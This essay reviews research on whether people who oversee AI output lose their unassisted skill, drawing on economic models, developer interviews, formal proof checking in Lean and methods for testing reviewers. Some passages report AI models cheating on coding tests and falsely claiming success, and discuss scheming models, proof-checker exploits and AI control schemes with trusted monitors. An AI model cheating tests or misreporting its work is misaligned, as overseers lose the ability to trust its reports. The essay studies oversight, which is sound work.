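The developer who used Go read every line and thought the code "looked legit", but admitted to being no judge of the language. More time or effort would not have helped much. This is the clearest case in the interviews of someone approving work they could not properly judge, and it involves no deskilling, because the developer had never known Go well. AI makes such cases more common by letting people work in areas they have never learned. Anthropic's engineers also reported working outside their expertise, including a backend specialist who built a complex user interface with Claude.

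Developers could still read closely when they thought it mattered. One read and approved every line of serious software, because colleagues' decisions relied on this developer knowing exactly how it worked. Another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. These differences suggest the developers were partly choosing how much to check. Mitchell and colleagues describe a less deliberate decline in checking, "approval fatigue", in which people stop attending to what they approve after an agent repeatedly asks them for permission.

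These 17 developers are not typical programmers. Dhanorkar and colleagues sought out heavy users of agents, and 12 of the 17 worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. Developers elsewhere were often reluctant to take part because of confidentiality agreements. The participants mostly gave agents small tasks, so their habits may be a poor guide to how people check the longer tasks that agents do now. The researchers also relied on what developers said about their checking and did not test it.

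Developers have since passed much of the checking itself to AI. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found that they handed review to agents more than any other part of supervision. Some looked at the work themselves only after several rounds of AI review, reasoning that "agents and humans catch different types of errors". If so, using both may catch more errors than using either alone. But the developer then sees mostly the errors that the agents missed, and so gets less practice with the routine errors they would have to catch if the agents failed. Other developers kept some supervision for themselves to maintain their understanding of the work.

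### Outside evaluators

Independent evaluators such as METR also have more material than people can read. Reading 5,000 test transcripts at ten minutes each takes more than 800 hours, or about five months of full-time work. Evaluators can instead read a sample, search for particular words or have an AI pick out the interesting cases. Those who read only what an AI selects mostly practice judging problems, and they get less practice at finding them than they would from reading a random sample.

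Less is known about how evaluators divide their time between these methods than about how Anthropic's own monitoring staff do. Kwa's estimate for METR, which Claude checked, is an example of an evaluator relying on AI for one task, but it does not cover reading transcripts. The amount of material is likely to grow because, according to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to employees'.

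Bodkin and colleagues expect even people who audit human understanding to use AI. They propose comprehension audits, in which developers explain their work to independent auditors without AI's help. The auditors could use AI to prepare, but would have to base their judgements on their own understanding. A review board would look for signs that the auditors had relied on AI too much.

Evaluators may also miss more errors because the errors have become harder to see. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK government's AI Security Institute, make this argument about safety research done by AI in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. They point out that developers train models to produce work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be those that people are least likely to notice. AI may also make mistakes that a human researcher would not, and that reviewers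 therefore do not look for. In their example, an AI designs a test of whether another model is secretly pursuing its own goals, and gives the file a name that reveals the test's purpose to that model.

Bowkis and colleagues present an argument but no measurements of reviewers. If they are right, a falling detection rate would be poor evidence of deskilling. An evaluator who caught 15 of 20 errors in one year's models and 8 of 20 in the next year's might be just as skilled as before but facing harder errors. Separating the two explanations would require testing the evaluator on equally difficult errors in both years.

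## Why would an organisation let its overseers lose skill?

Organisations sometimes lose a skill because nobody checks whether staff still have it. According to UQ Business School's *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (2024), an accounting firm that forgot how to track fixed assets learned of the loss only after a client found errors. But many managers can see the problem coming. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites a Boston Consulting Group survey in which about half of business leaders said they already observed deskilling. An organisation that foresees the loss may still accept it, because keeping people in practice costs money continually and is useful mainly when the AI fails.

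Economists have built several models of this choice, which show how a well-run organisation could end up with weak overseers but not how many organisations have.

### A better checker makes skill worth less

In Gan and Gan's model, an organisation decides how much practice and training to give the people who review its work. Reviewers look for errors using evidence from basic checks that need no special training, their own skill, and an automated checker. This evidence adds up, but once reviewers detect most errors, each further piece helps less than the last. If the checker catches nearly every error, skilled reviewers can add little, so the organisation gains less from providing practice and training.

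The formula uses the sensitivity index, d′, which measures how well someone tells faulty work from sound work:

d′² = B + K + G

B is the evidence from basic checks, K is the reviewers' skill, and G is the evidence from the checker, which is zero when the checker is down. If the organisation accepts false alarms on 5% of sound work, reviewers detect a share Φ(d′ − 1.645) of the errors, where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve below x. The formula gives these results when skill rises from one unit to two and B is 0.25, the value Gan and Gan use.

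| Checker | Errors detected, K = 1 | Errors detected, K = 2 | Extra errors caught per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down (G = 0) | 29.9% | 44.2% | 143 |
| Weak (G = 2.25) | 58.9% | 68.3% | 94 |
| Strong (G = 16) | 99.4% | 99.6% | 2 |

An extra unit of skill is worth most when the checker is down. On most days the checker is working, and if it is strong, the organisation gains almost nothing from that extra unit.

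Gan and Gan then simulated three organisations that differ only in how good their checker is. Each one anticipates the loss of skill, suffers the full harm from every missed error, and chooses the practice and training that minimise its total expected cost. Skill fades by 15% per period unless the organisation renews it. The checker is down 20% of the time, in outages that average about eight periods. The percentages in the table come from this simulation, which uses parameters Gan and Gan chose for illustration, and not from observations of real organisations.

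| Checker | Routine work kept as practice | Detection, checker working | Detection when it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

When the best checker fails after working well for a long time, reviewers detect 21.5% of errors, not much more than the 12.6% that untrained people would detect. The organisation still trains its staff a little, because the first few units of training cost less than having people do routine work by hand. It recovers within about ten periods, but only because it starts rebuilding skill at once and new training takes effect in the next period.

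### What the organisation gets in return

The organisation with the best checker has made a reasonable choice by its own standards. Over a long simulated history that includes the interruptions, it misses 8.8% of errors, while the organisation with the least informative checker misses 15.0%. It does worse only during interruptions, when it misses 41.3% of errors against 23.0%. Whether the best checker is worth having therefore depends on how much damage an error can do during interruptions.

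A regulator or a cautious board could instead require overseers to keep a minimum level of skill, such as enough to detect half of all errors whenever the checker fails. In the simulation, this adds no cost with the two weaker checkers, because organisations using them already have enough skill. With the best checker, it raises the organisation's costs by about 15%, from 0.70 to 0.81 per period in the model's units. That is still well below the 1.20 that the organisation with the intermediate checker pays.

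A guarantee also means the organisation doesn't have to estimate how often the checker will fail, which is hard for rare events. The organisation can get part of the way to a guarantee without more skill by accepting more false alarms during an interruption. If the organisation with the best checker lets reviewers flag 20% of sound work instead of 5%, it detects 50.6% of errors at the start of an interruption but holds up four times as much sound work.

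An organisation has even less reason to maintain skill when other people suffer from the errors. Suppose a software supplier bears 30% of the harm when a fault gets through, and its customers bear the rest. The supplier pays the whole cost of practice but receives less than a third of the benefit. With the intermediate checker, it keeps 0.57 units of skill instead of 2.46, and detects 23% of errors when the checker first fails instead of 50%. If it bears less than 3.4% of the harm, it never invests in skill. That threshold rises to 6.1% if the checker is down just as often but its failures are scattered at random, because skill is less valuable without long interruptions.

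Making organisations liable for the harm would bring their choices closer to what their customers want. But the organisation that detects 21.5% of errors already bears all the harm, so liability alone does not guarantee a minimum.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) extends the argument about harm to others to the whole economy. It predicts that as AI gets cheaper and human checking does not, firms will deploy work that nobody has verified, because they keep the gains while others bear much of the risk. It also describes a "Codifier's Curse", in which experts have good reason to turn what they know into training data for the systems that replace them. These predictions are theoretical, and how much unverified work firms will deploy depends partly on whether customers and insurers tolerate it.

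### Why retraining may come too late

An organisation might plan to let skill lapse and retrain people when the checker fails. Gan and Gan calculate how much skill it would need to hold in reserve until the retraining takes effect. Suppose the work requires a skill level of 1, people lose 10% of their skill each period, and new training first helps four periods after the checker fails. Reviewers who start at 1 fall below the required level after one period and drop to 0.729 after three. To still have 1 after three periods, they must start with 1 ÷ 0.729, or about 1.372.

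In general, the starting skill must be the required skill divided by qᴸ⁻¹, where q is the share of skill that survives each period and L is the number of periods before new training helps. If skill falls by the same 10% each period and new training takes eight periods to help, reviewers would need to start with 2.09 times the required skill.

The loss rate and the wait are hypothetical. The organisation would need hardly any extra skill if its staff relearned in hours, as the commercial pilots did, but much more if they took two years, like the accountants. It could also need less if some training were already under way, the checker returned sooner, or checking by hand during the interruption restored the skill.

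### Where the model breaks down

The central result holds only if improving the checker makes human skill less useful while the checker is working. Some tools make skill more useful instead. A checker that produces cryptic warnings may be worth much more to an expert than to a novice, so an organisation that improves it would have reason to keep more experts. In Gan and Gan's formula, a better checker can make skill more useful only when the organisation tolerates false alarms on less than about 2.3% of sound work and reviewers detect fewer than half of the errors. Real tools may not follow the formula, because the checker and the reviewer may detect the same things, or each may help the other detect more.

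Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model this distinction by splitting the benefit of AI into a part that is the same for everyone and a part that grows with the user's skill. Their example of the first is drafting reports from templates, where a senior partner gains only slightly more from AI than a new recruit. Their example of the second is advising clients on strategy, where AI is of little use to someone who does not know what to ask. When the second part is large, people are more likely to end up better off with AI in the long run.

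The organisation in Gan and Gan's model may also keep its overseers' skill if practice takes little time. They assume that practice slows work down because people working by hand are slower than the automated system. If short exercises with planted errors maintained the skill just as well, even an organisation with an excellent checker would have little reason to let that skill decline. Gan and Gan acknowledge that existing evidence does not isolate the effect of less practice on detection, so nobody knows how much practice a given detection rate requires.

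The simulation also assumes that errors are equally common whether or not the checker is working. A botched software update could disable the checker and introduce faults at the same time. Someone trying to slip an error past the reviewers could wait for the start of an interruption that follows a long working spell, when the organisation with the best checker misses 78.5% of errors, compared with 8.8% on average. A guaranteed minimum protects against this timing because it applies on every date. It does not protect against kinds of error that the organisation never thought to include, or against an attacker who makes many attempts.

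In the model, the interruption starts when people realise that the checker has failed. If it fails without anyone noticing, reviewers may keep trusting it, and automation bias may lead even well-practised ones to miss errors.

### Profit, wages and competitors

In Gan and Gan's model, reviewers contribute even when the AI is working normally. In the model by Singh and colleagues, staff are less productive than the AI, so involving them lowers output whenever the AI works. The firm involves them only to build skill for the times when the AI fails, and it must pay more skilled workers higher wages. When workers cannot leave, a more reliable AI leads the firm to involve them less, because it expects to need them less often.

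However, as the AI fails less often, workers must be involved in more of the work to keep their skill, because they learn from handling its failures. Singh and colleagues give the share of work that must go through a person to hold skill steady as γ ÷ (φπ + γ), where γ is the rate at which people forget, φ the rate at which they learn and π the chance that the AI fails. With two of their illustrative values (γ = 0.3 and φ = 0.5), a person must be involved in 57% of the work if the AI fails 45% of the time, 92% if it fails 5% of the time, and 98% if it fails 1% of the time.

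*The Institutional Window* (2026) applies this reasoning to radiology and concludes that a department would need its radiologists to read more than nine in ten cases without decisive input from the AI. Few hospitals would buy an AI under that condition. But the calculation assumes that people learn nothing from checking AI output that turns out to be correct. If they learn half as much from that as from handling a failure, the required share at a 5% failure rate drops from 92% to 53%. How much AI help a department must give up to keep the skill therefore depends heavily on whether reviewing AI output builds it, which researchers have not settled.

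Staff can also take their skills to another employer. In one of Singh and colleagues' examples, workers can move between two otherwise identical firms, one that involves its workers fully and one that does not involve them at all. The second firm earns more per worker (7.732 against 7.465) because it later hires people whom the first firm trained. The example assumes an AI that fails 72% of the time at first and 48% later, so it shows that free-riding is possible but is weak evidence about firms with reliable tools. Mobility can also encourage firms to maintain skill. If wages are similar everywhere, a firm can attract ambitious workers by offering jobs that build their skills.

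Managers who expect to leave soon also have less reason to protect their workers' skill. In Caosun and Aral's model, even a decision-maker who fully anticipates the loss of skill adopts AI if the early gains outweigh the later losses. They compare a manager who looks three years ahead with a worker planning a ten-year career. The manager has the worker use AI at nearly twice the intensity the worker would choose (0.26 against 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1), which leaves the worker with 75% of their potential skill instead of 86%. The manager benefits from the rise in output and may have left by the time the loss shows.

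### Is mostly reliable AI the most dangerous kind?

In *When AI Leads to Skill Decay*, a podcast from Dartmouth's Tuck School of Business, Alva Taylor and Rob Shumsky use a model they built with James Siderius to argue that AI is most dangerous when it is usually right. People keep checking an AI that is obviously bad, and they can safely stop checking one that never errs. When the AI is usually right, they are tempted to pass on its output unchecked because they do not bear the full consequences of its mistakes, and their skills then fade. The firm has to pay more to keep them alert, so an improvement in the AI can reduce the firm's profits.

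Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon conclude that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI errors become rarer, according to the Wharton School's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. A firm may then rationally accept occasional failures, delay adopting the AI, or choose a less reliable one that keeps people engaged.

These results appear to conflict with those of Singh and colleagues, who conclude that people can learn most from a moderately reliable AI because they both see it work and practise taking over. The results differ because Singh and colleagues let the firm set how involved workers are, whereas the Dartmouth researchers let workers choose whether to check. An AI that fails fairly often offers plenty of practice, but only to people paying attention.

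Gan and Gan's simulation suggests that the danger is greatest at a different level of AI quality, because reviewers end up weakest with the best checker. The two models are compatible if they concern different kinds of harm. Total damage may be greatest with a middling AI, which still makes many errors that people have stopped looking for, while a single rare failure may do the most damage with an excellent AI. Taylor adds that AI may always be middling at some tasks, because people give better AI harder ones.

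Shumsky also mentions that people who know they can retrain quickly later may pay less attention now. By the reserve calculation, faster retraining lets an organisation hold less skill, but it might also make reviewers less careful while the checker is running.

In the Dartmouth model, skill loss is not inevitable. Firms tend to keep expertise where mistakes have serious consequences, as in health care, and rely on AI with little oversight where they have minor ones, as in call centres. For very complex tasks, firms often end up either with non-experts who rely on the AI or with highly skilled people who stay fully engaged. The podcast and the Wharton summary both describe theoretical results, not measurements of overseers.

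### What the individual overseer has to gain

An organisation may want skilled overseers and still reward them for something else. Suppose Dana, the imaginary code reviewer, gets a bonus for every change that turns out to be correct, and checking a change carefully takes effort she values at $1. If one AI-written change in ten has a bug she would otherwise miss, checking earns her an extra bonus one time in ten, so the bonus must be at least $10 to make checking worth her effort. If only one in 1,000 has such a bug, the bonus must be at least $1,000.

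Yin, Su and Li prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) that every payment rule based only on the accuracy of the finished work runs into this problem, although the cost may rise more slowly under more elaborate rules. They propose planting known errors and paying reviewers for catching them. If one change in 20 contained a planted error, a $20 bonus for each one caught would be enough to make checking worthwhile, however rarely the AI erred. The model leaves out that real reviewers also care about their reputation and the quality of their work.

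Such bonuses reward Dana for paying attention with her checker on, but she may still get no credit for practising without it. Say she reviews 60 changes a day with the checker and 20 without. If she switches it off every Friday, she reviews 260 changes a week instead of 300. A manager who counts changes will see that she reviews 13% fewer than her colleagues. The practice helps only if the checker fails, perhaps after she has moved to another job.

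The incentive to skip practice may be strongest early in a career. *The AI Expertise Paradox*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that people who take time to master a subject risk falling behind peers who use AI to produce more. Promotion often depends on early output, such as papers published, legal briefs written or patients treated. AI can raise that output without raising the person's skill, as it did on average for the junior patent lawyers in Autor's experiment.

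People who are poor at checking may also be the most tempted to hand work over to AI. In the model from *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a more capable AI can lead such workers to delegate so much that the quality of their work falls. If this happens to novice overseers, a better tool would give them less practice when they most need it.

Some people have a reason to protect their skills, because other employers will pay for them. Caosun and Aral expect a software engineer in a city with many employers to resist work that erodes their coding ability, whereas one in a company town has much less reason to object.

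## When is unassisted skill worth keeping?

Unassisted skill is worth the effort of keeping only where a practised person would catch errors that nothing else would catch in time. Software can now verify some kinds of work more reliably than any reader can, and some AI output is too long or too strange for even an expert to judge. Practice helps little in either case. A great deal of work, including much of AI safety research, fits neither case.

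### The case for letting it go

People have given up many skills to tools without obvious harm. Margondai and colleagues note that Plato condemned writing for much the same reason people now worry about AI, yet hardly anyone thinks literacy has weakened the mind. Relying on a good tool can also reduce errors overall. AI-supported breast screening in Sweden found more cancers than standard reading. In Gan and Gan's simulation, the organisation with the weakest reviewers missed fewer errors over the long run than the one with the strongest.

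Human review can make results worse. Margondai and colleagues cite Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone. But when the AI was better at the task than the person, the two together did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. The exact figures may not apply to today's AI, because most of the experiments used simpler systems and the results varied widely.

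When the person was better than the AI, the two together beat the person alone by 0.46 standard deviations. Skill therefore seems to affect whether a reviewer helps, and a reviewer whose skill fades while the AI improves may start to make results worse. An organisation could respond by maintaining the reviewer's skill or by dropping the review. Margondai and colleagues favour automating such tasks openly, because a reviewer who adds nothing still makes the process look safe.

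A second AI can also check the first. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that a mathematician posted a 940-page human-written draft proof of the hypothesis the day after an AI proof appeared. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in the draft, faster than most human reviewers could have read it.

Mitchell and colleagues reply to several versions of the claim that human oversight is becoming obsolete. They answer the argument that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines by saying that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions the user has to authorise. They agree that better tools will help, but argue that no interface can make up for a reviewer who is exhausted or lacks the necessary skill. They also doubt that training AI on human approval will make oversight unnecessary,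 since people tend to approve of fluent, confident answers even when those answers make them less sceptical.

These replies support oversight more strongly than they support unassisted skill. Someone could accept all of them and still want overseers to always use the best tools available. The case for unassisted skill has to rest on situations where the tools fail and a person would do better.

### Work that no unassisted person can judge

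Practice is worth only as much as it improves results. Suppose Dana, the imaginary code reviewer, finds 15 of 20 seeded errors when she is in practice and 8 when she is not, so practice helps her find seven more. If a much stronger AI writes the next batch of code, and its mistakes are so subtle that she finds two when she is in practice and one when she is not, practice helps her find only one more.

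Some AI output is already too long for anyone to read in practice. Torres reports that written versions of the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to more than 250,000 pages. A mathematician who read 100 pages a day would need almost seven years to finish.

AI work can be hard for people to check for reasons other than its length. Bowkis and colleagues expect that research on making very capable AI safe may come to depend on arguments people cannot follow, because the arguments use unfamiliar concepts or because the AI has learned rules of thumb from more data than any person could absorb. Gan and Gan say their framework does not protect against errors that people cannot evaluate. Keeping staff in practice for such work could do harm if it persuades managers that someone is checking it.

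But people can still catch much of what strong AI gets wrong. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. They consider many such errors relatively easy to catch for now, though they expect this to change as the work gets harder. A person may also judge part of a piece of work without following all of it. For example, an overseer who can't follow an AI's statistics may still see that its experiment tested the wrong model.

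### When the automated checker fails

Interruptions in AI assistance are a reason to keep unassisted skill only if people work through them. Software teams can easily do this without noticing, because code can compile even when a scanner has failed to analyse it, as Gan and Gan point out.

A checker can also run normally on work outside the range its makers tested. Unassisted skill may protect less here than it seems to, because the people who take over also face unfamiliar cases. Practising on routine errors may not prepare them for these cases, just as rehearsing familiar failures did not seem to help Casner's airline pilots.

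The third danger is a checker that makes the same mistakes as the AI it checks. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 code changes, ten of which contain an error, and the checker normally misses one error in ten. If the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the writer's, about one error gets through. If both models learned the same wrong idea from the same data, five might get through, and the checker's good record on other people's code would not reveal the problem. A reviewer who catches only half of the remaining errors would stop two or three in the second case, but on average only half an error in the first.

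The reviewer adds this much only if their mistakes differ from the AI's. Gan and Gan warn that a person and a second model may both rely on the same incorrect reference material. A reviewer who starts by reading the AI's explanation may be no more independent than another copy of the AI.

Organisations can often protect themselves in other ways, such as delaying a decision, suspending the service, bringing in outside experts or using a second checker. Gan and Gan conclude that the skill an organisation must hold in reserve can then be "small or zero". Delay is an option for a company that can hold back a software update until its checker returns, but not for a surgeon in the middle of an operation.

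These alternatives matter most when an organisation can tolerate almost no misses. In Gan and Gan's example, reviewers who must catch 99% of attempted attacks while the checker is down need about six times as much skill as the organisation with the intermediate checker maintains. Few organisations would pay to maintain that much. Some schemes for controlling an untrusted AI avoid the need for this skill by discarding a suspicious output and using the work of a weaker, trusted model instead.

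### Formal proof

The clearest case of a check that replaces human skill is in mathematics. In the proof language Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude and written in 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, and had been open for more than 150 years.

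The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four points.

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct.
2. The code compiles.
3. The code proves exactly that statement.
4. Several independent proof checkers accept it.

Nobody had to understand the Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis to establish that it is correct, so a mathematician who had lost the ability to check a long argument line by line would have been no worse at establishing this. A 265-page guide to the proof, written with AI, is unfinished and rests on 13 hypotheses that it does not prove outright (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

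This applies only to work that comes with a formal proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog. By mid-November, a sign error had led OpenAI to retract three of the papers without Lean code.

Proof checkers can have flaws. Lean's creator writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) that AI agents became very good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel during 2026. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof, but Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had not seen an agent do so unless asked to.

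Lean's developers responded with more checkers. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both the checker and that proof under Breitner's supervision, so relying on con-leche alone to check Claude's mathematics would be questionable. But Lean's official kernel and several checkers from other developers also accepted the Riemann proof. Breitner explains that a bug in one checker would hopefully not be in another. The same reasoning favours a human reviewer who makes different mistakes from the AI, but here the independent checks came from other software.

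### What the proof checker leaves to people

Lean's kernel checks whether a proof establishes a statement, but people still have to decide whether the statement matches what they meant. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with three Lean versions of a standard theorem, that every continuous function on a compact set reaches a maximum.

| Version | What is wrong with it | Could it pass the kernel? |
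|---|---|---|
| States the theorem fully | Nothing | Yes |
| Leaves out that the set must contain at least one point | It is false, because an empty set has no maximum | No, because nobody can prove it |
| Says that for each point, some point has a value at least as high | It is trivially true, because each point matches itself | Yes, and the proof is very short |

The third version is the dangerous one, because a reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof would believe that the AI had proved the real theorem. According to the paper, current systems for translating mathematics into Lean accept all three versions as valid translations. To spot the difference, a person must know the theorem and be able to read the formal language.

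For the Riemann hypothesis, people had done this work in advance. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that gave Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, a formal statement of the hypothesis. Experts had checked that statement before there was any proof. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's code proved the same statement.

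People sometimes need to write and check very little. Anthropic reports that when Claude agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 2026, people wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the goal. The agents wrote thousands of lines of intermediate claims, which nobody needed to vet because a useless claim could waste the agents' time but could not make Lean accept a false conclusion.

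AI is also taking over some of the remaining work. In *Beyond the Library* (2026), an AI judge translates a formal Lean statement back into ordinary language and checks whether it matches the original. Another tool first removes the comments left by the AI that wrote the code, so they cannot influence the judge. If the judge and the model that wrote the code are similar, they may misread the original in the same way.

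Software could follow the same path. Proving that a program meets its specification used to be so slow that few people tried. Langley (2026) reports in *We have proof automation now* that in one well-known project, proving took about ten times as long as designing and writing the code. AI removes much of that labour. Langley writes that, in theory, only the existence of a proof matters once the statement being proved is correct. But that statement is harder to get right for most software than for mathematics. A proof that Dana's program sorts customers by surname is no help if the business needed them sorted by date.

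### Research judgement has no such checker

Mechanical checking is much less suited to deciding whether a new AI model is safe. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear standards of success, from fuzzy ones, on which reasonable experts may disagree. Writing the code for an experiment is crisp, but deciding what the result implies about a model's behaviour in the world is fuzzy. Developers can't safely give a powerful model the chance to cause serious harm and see what it does, so they have to test something else, such as its honesty in an artificial scenario, and then judge how much the results reveal.

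That judgement can contain unnoticed errors even when every experiment is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten AI-written papers, each giving evidence that the next model is not scheming (covertly pursuing its own goals). If each paper has a 20% chance of being misleading and those chances are independent, all ten mislead about once in ten million cases. If all ten depend on the same assumption and mislead only when it is wrong, the chance is 20%. AI agents that share weights and training data are more likely to share assumptions, and those assumptions are harder to spot when there are more papers.

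In most sciences, later work eventually exposes such mistakes. For decades, physicists believed that an invisible medium carried light, until experiments and Einstein's theory led them to abandon the idea. AI safety researchers may not have that much time, because a developer could release a dangerous model based on a mistaken assessment.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that human judgement on these tasks is systematically flawed, so better-trained reviewers would probably not be enough, and they call for research on training AI to do such work reliably. There is still a modest case for human skill here, because an AI judge trained on human approval inherits people's blind spots and may add some of its own, and for now there is no independent checker to correct it.

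### Which skills to protect

No study has compared the value of different oversight skills as AI improves, so the table is an untested judgement based on the conditions above.

| Skill | What could replace it | Worth protecting? |
|---|---|---|
| Stating exactly what is wanted | AI can draft a statement, but people must confirm that it matches their intention | Yes |
| Noticing that something looks wrong | Automated monitors, mainly for kinds of problem that somebody expected | Yes |
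| Judging whether an experiment tests what it should | Another AI, which may share the first one's assumptions | Yes |
| Choosing what to inspect | An AI filter, whose omissions nobody sees unless people also look at random samples | Yes |
| Checking a formal proof step by step | Several independent proof checkers | No |
| Remembering a programming language's exact rules | Compilers and documentation | No |

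People may need the least practice at saying what they want. Margondai and colleagues argue that handing work to AI weakens people's ability to verify results but does not obviously weaken their ability to choose goals. Stating a goal precisely is harder, as the missing condition about empty sets shows, and probably does need practice.

Choosing what to inspect may be the easiest skill to lose without noticing, because people who read only what an AI has selected seldom practise it. People also need some ability to investigate the anomalies they notice, since Casner's pilots saw that an instrument was wrong and many still followed it.

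Reading code for bugs is the skill for which this question is hardest to answer. A company could let much of it go if its programs come with machine-checked proofs of everything that matters. But if the only other reviewer is an AI closely related to the model that wrote the code, the company has good reason to keep the skill, at least while its programmers can still find bugs that the AI misses. Even skills that experienced staff can safely let lapse may be worth teaching to newcomers once, because nobody has established whether people can learn to judge work they have never done.

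## How can anyone tell whether the skill is still there?

An organisation's ordinary records won't show whether its overseers still have their unassisted skill. Everyday results come from people and tools together, so they can improve while the people get worse. Logged hours don't show it either, since two reviewers may each record 40 hours of reviewing in a month, one by tracing faults through the code and the other by approving whatever the checker passes. Self-ratings also mislead, as they did for the airline pilots who overestimated their instrument flying.

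### Testing people on cases with known answers

Gan and Gan propose testing reviewers directly, with and without their checker, on cases they have not seen. Independent experts establish beforehand which cases are faulty. Real errors may be too rare to fill a test, so the organisation can plant errors in work that experts have already verified. To test people who review AI-written research, for example, it could reverse a sign, use an unsuitable statistical test or let test data leak into the training data.

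The test must also include sound cases, so that it counts false alarms. Suppose Dana, the imaginary code reviewer, and a colleague each find 75% of the seeded errors without the checker. Dana wrongly flags 5% of the sound changes, and her colleague wrongly flags 40%. The sensitivity index, d′, combines the two rates:

d′ = z(share of errors detected) − z(share of sound cases wrongly flagged)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50%, 0.67 for 75% and −1.645 for 5%. Dana's d′ is therefore 0.67 − (−1.645), or about 2.3, and her colleague's is about 0.9, while someone who guesses has a d′ of 0.

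The index also helps distinguish lost skill from a change in caution. Dana hears about her false alarms more often than her misses, so she may gradually flag less. If her detection rate falls from 75% to 60% and her false alarm rate from 5% to 2%, her d′ stays at about 2.3. She lets more errors through but can still tell faulty changes from sound ones as well as before. She needs to flag more readily, and retraining would not address that.

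### Separating the person's share from the tool's

Gan and Gan's example uses the organisation with the intermediate checker from their simulation. Its reviewers wrongly flag 5% of sound cases whether or not the checker is working.

| | Errors detected | d′ | d′ squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the checker | 50.0% | 0 + 1.645 = 1.645 | 2.71 |
| With the checker | 91.1% | 1.348 + 1.645 = 2.993 | 8.96 |

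Their formula adds evidence in units of d′ squared, so the checker contributes 8.96 − 2.71 = 6.25. Of the remaining 2.71, basic checks account for 0.25 and the reviewers' skill for 2.46. To detect 90% of errors without the checker, the reviewers would need a skill of 8.31, more than three times what they have.

Gan and Gan also recommend scoring the checker alone on the same cases. Suppose its squared d′ is 6.25 by itself, but reviewers using it detect only 85% of errors. Their squared d′ is about 7.2, so the checker has added only 4.5, less than it scores alone. The reviewers may be deferring to the checker instead of weighing its evidence against their own, or their judgments and the checker's may rest on the same evidence. A checker that reports only pass or fail can also produce this gap, because reviewers cannot see how confident it was. Repeating the checker's own test on recent work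 can reveal that it has stopped working well without anyone noticing.

The split between the checker's contribution and the reviewers' depends on the model's assumptions. If the checker helps skilled reviewers more than unskilled ones, the two contributions do not simply add up. The scores also cover only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

Suitable test material already exists for people who audit the outputs of untrustworthy AI. In some schemes for using such AI safely, a weaker, trusted model selects suspicious outputs for people to audit. Researchers produce deliberately harmful outputs to evaluate these schemes, but they assume that auditors always recognise them. Gan and Gan suggest testing the human auditors on those same outputs.

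### A slow decline is hard to see

With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, the d′ in Gan and Gan's example has a standard error of about 0.25. A reviewer whose true d′ is 1.645 would score between about 1.2 and 2.1 on 19 tests out of 20. The difference between two such tests a year apart has a standard error of about 0.35, so d′ would have to fall by about 0.7 before chance became an unlikely explanation. At the same false-alarm rate, that means detecting about a quarter of the errors instead of half.

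A gradual loss would be much smaller at first. In Gan and Gan's simulation, skill fades by 15% per period without practice. At that rate, this reviewer's d′ would drop by only 0.12 in the first period, and detection would fall from 50% to about 45%. Two tests of this size could reliably show the loss only after about eight periods without practice.

Adding sound cases helps most, because 100 of them produce only about five false alarms. With 400 sound cases, the standard error falls to 0.16. But at ten minutes per case, a 500-case test takes more than two working weeks.

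Testing a team is more practical than testing individuals. If 40 reviewers each take the 200-case test twice, the standard error of their average change is about 0.06, ignoring differences in how fast individuals decline. An average fall of 0.12 would be just detectable. A team could therefore learn that it is losing skill well before it could tell which members are losing it.

### Finding out whether the tool caused the decline

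Falling scores alone do not show that the tool caused the decline. Gan and Gan propose a staggered rollout, in which every team eventually gets the checker, in a random order. Suppose an organisation divides its teams into three groups and tests everyone's unassisted skill every six months. The table shows how long each group has used the checker at each test.

| | Start | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |
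|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Not yet | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| Group B | Not yet | Not yet | 6 months | 12 months |
| Group C | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet | 6 months |

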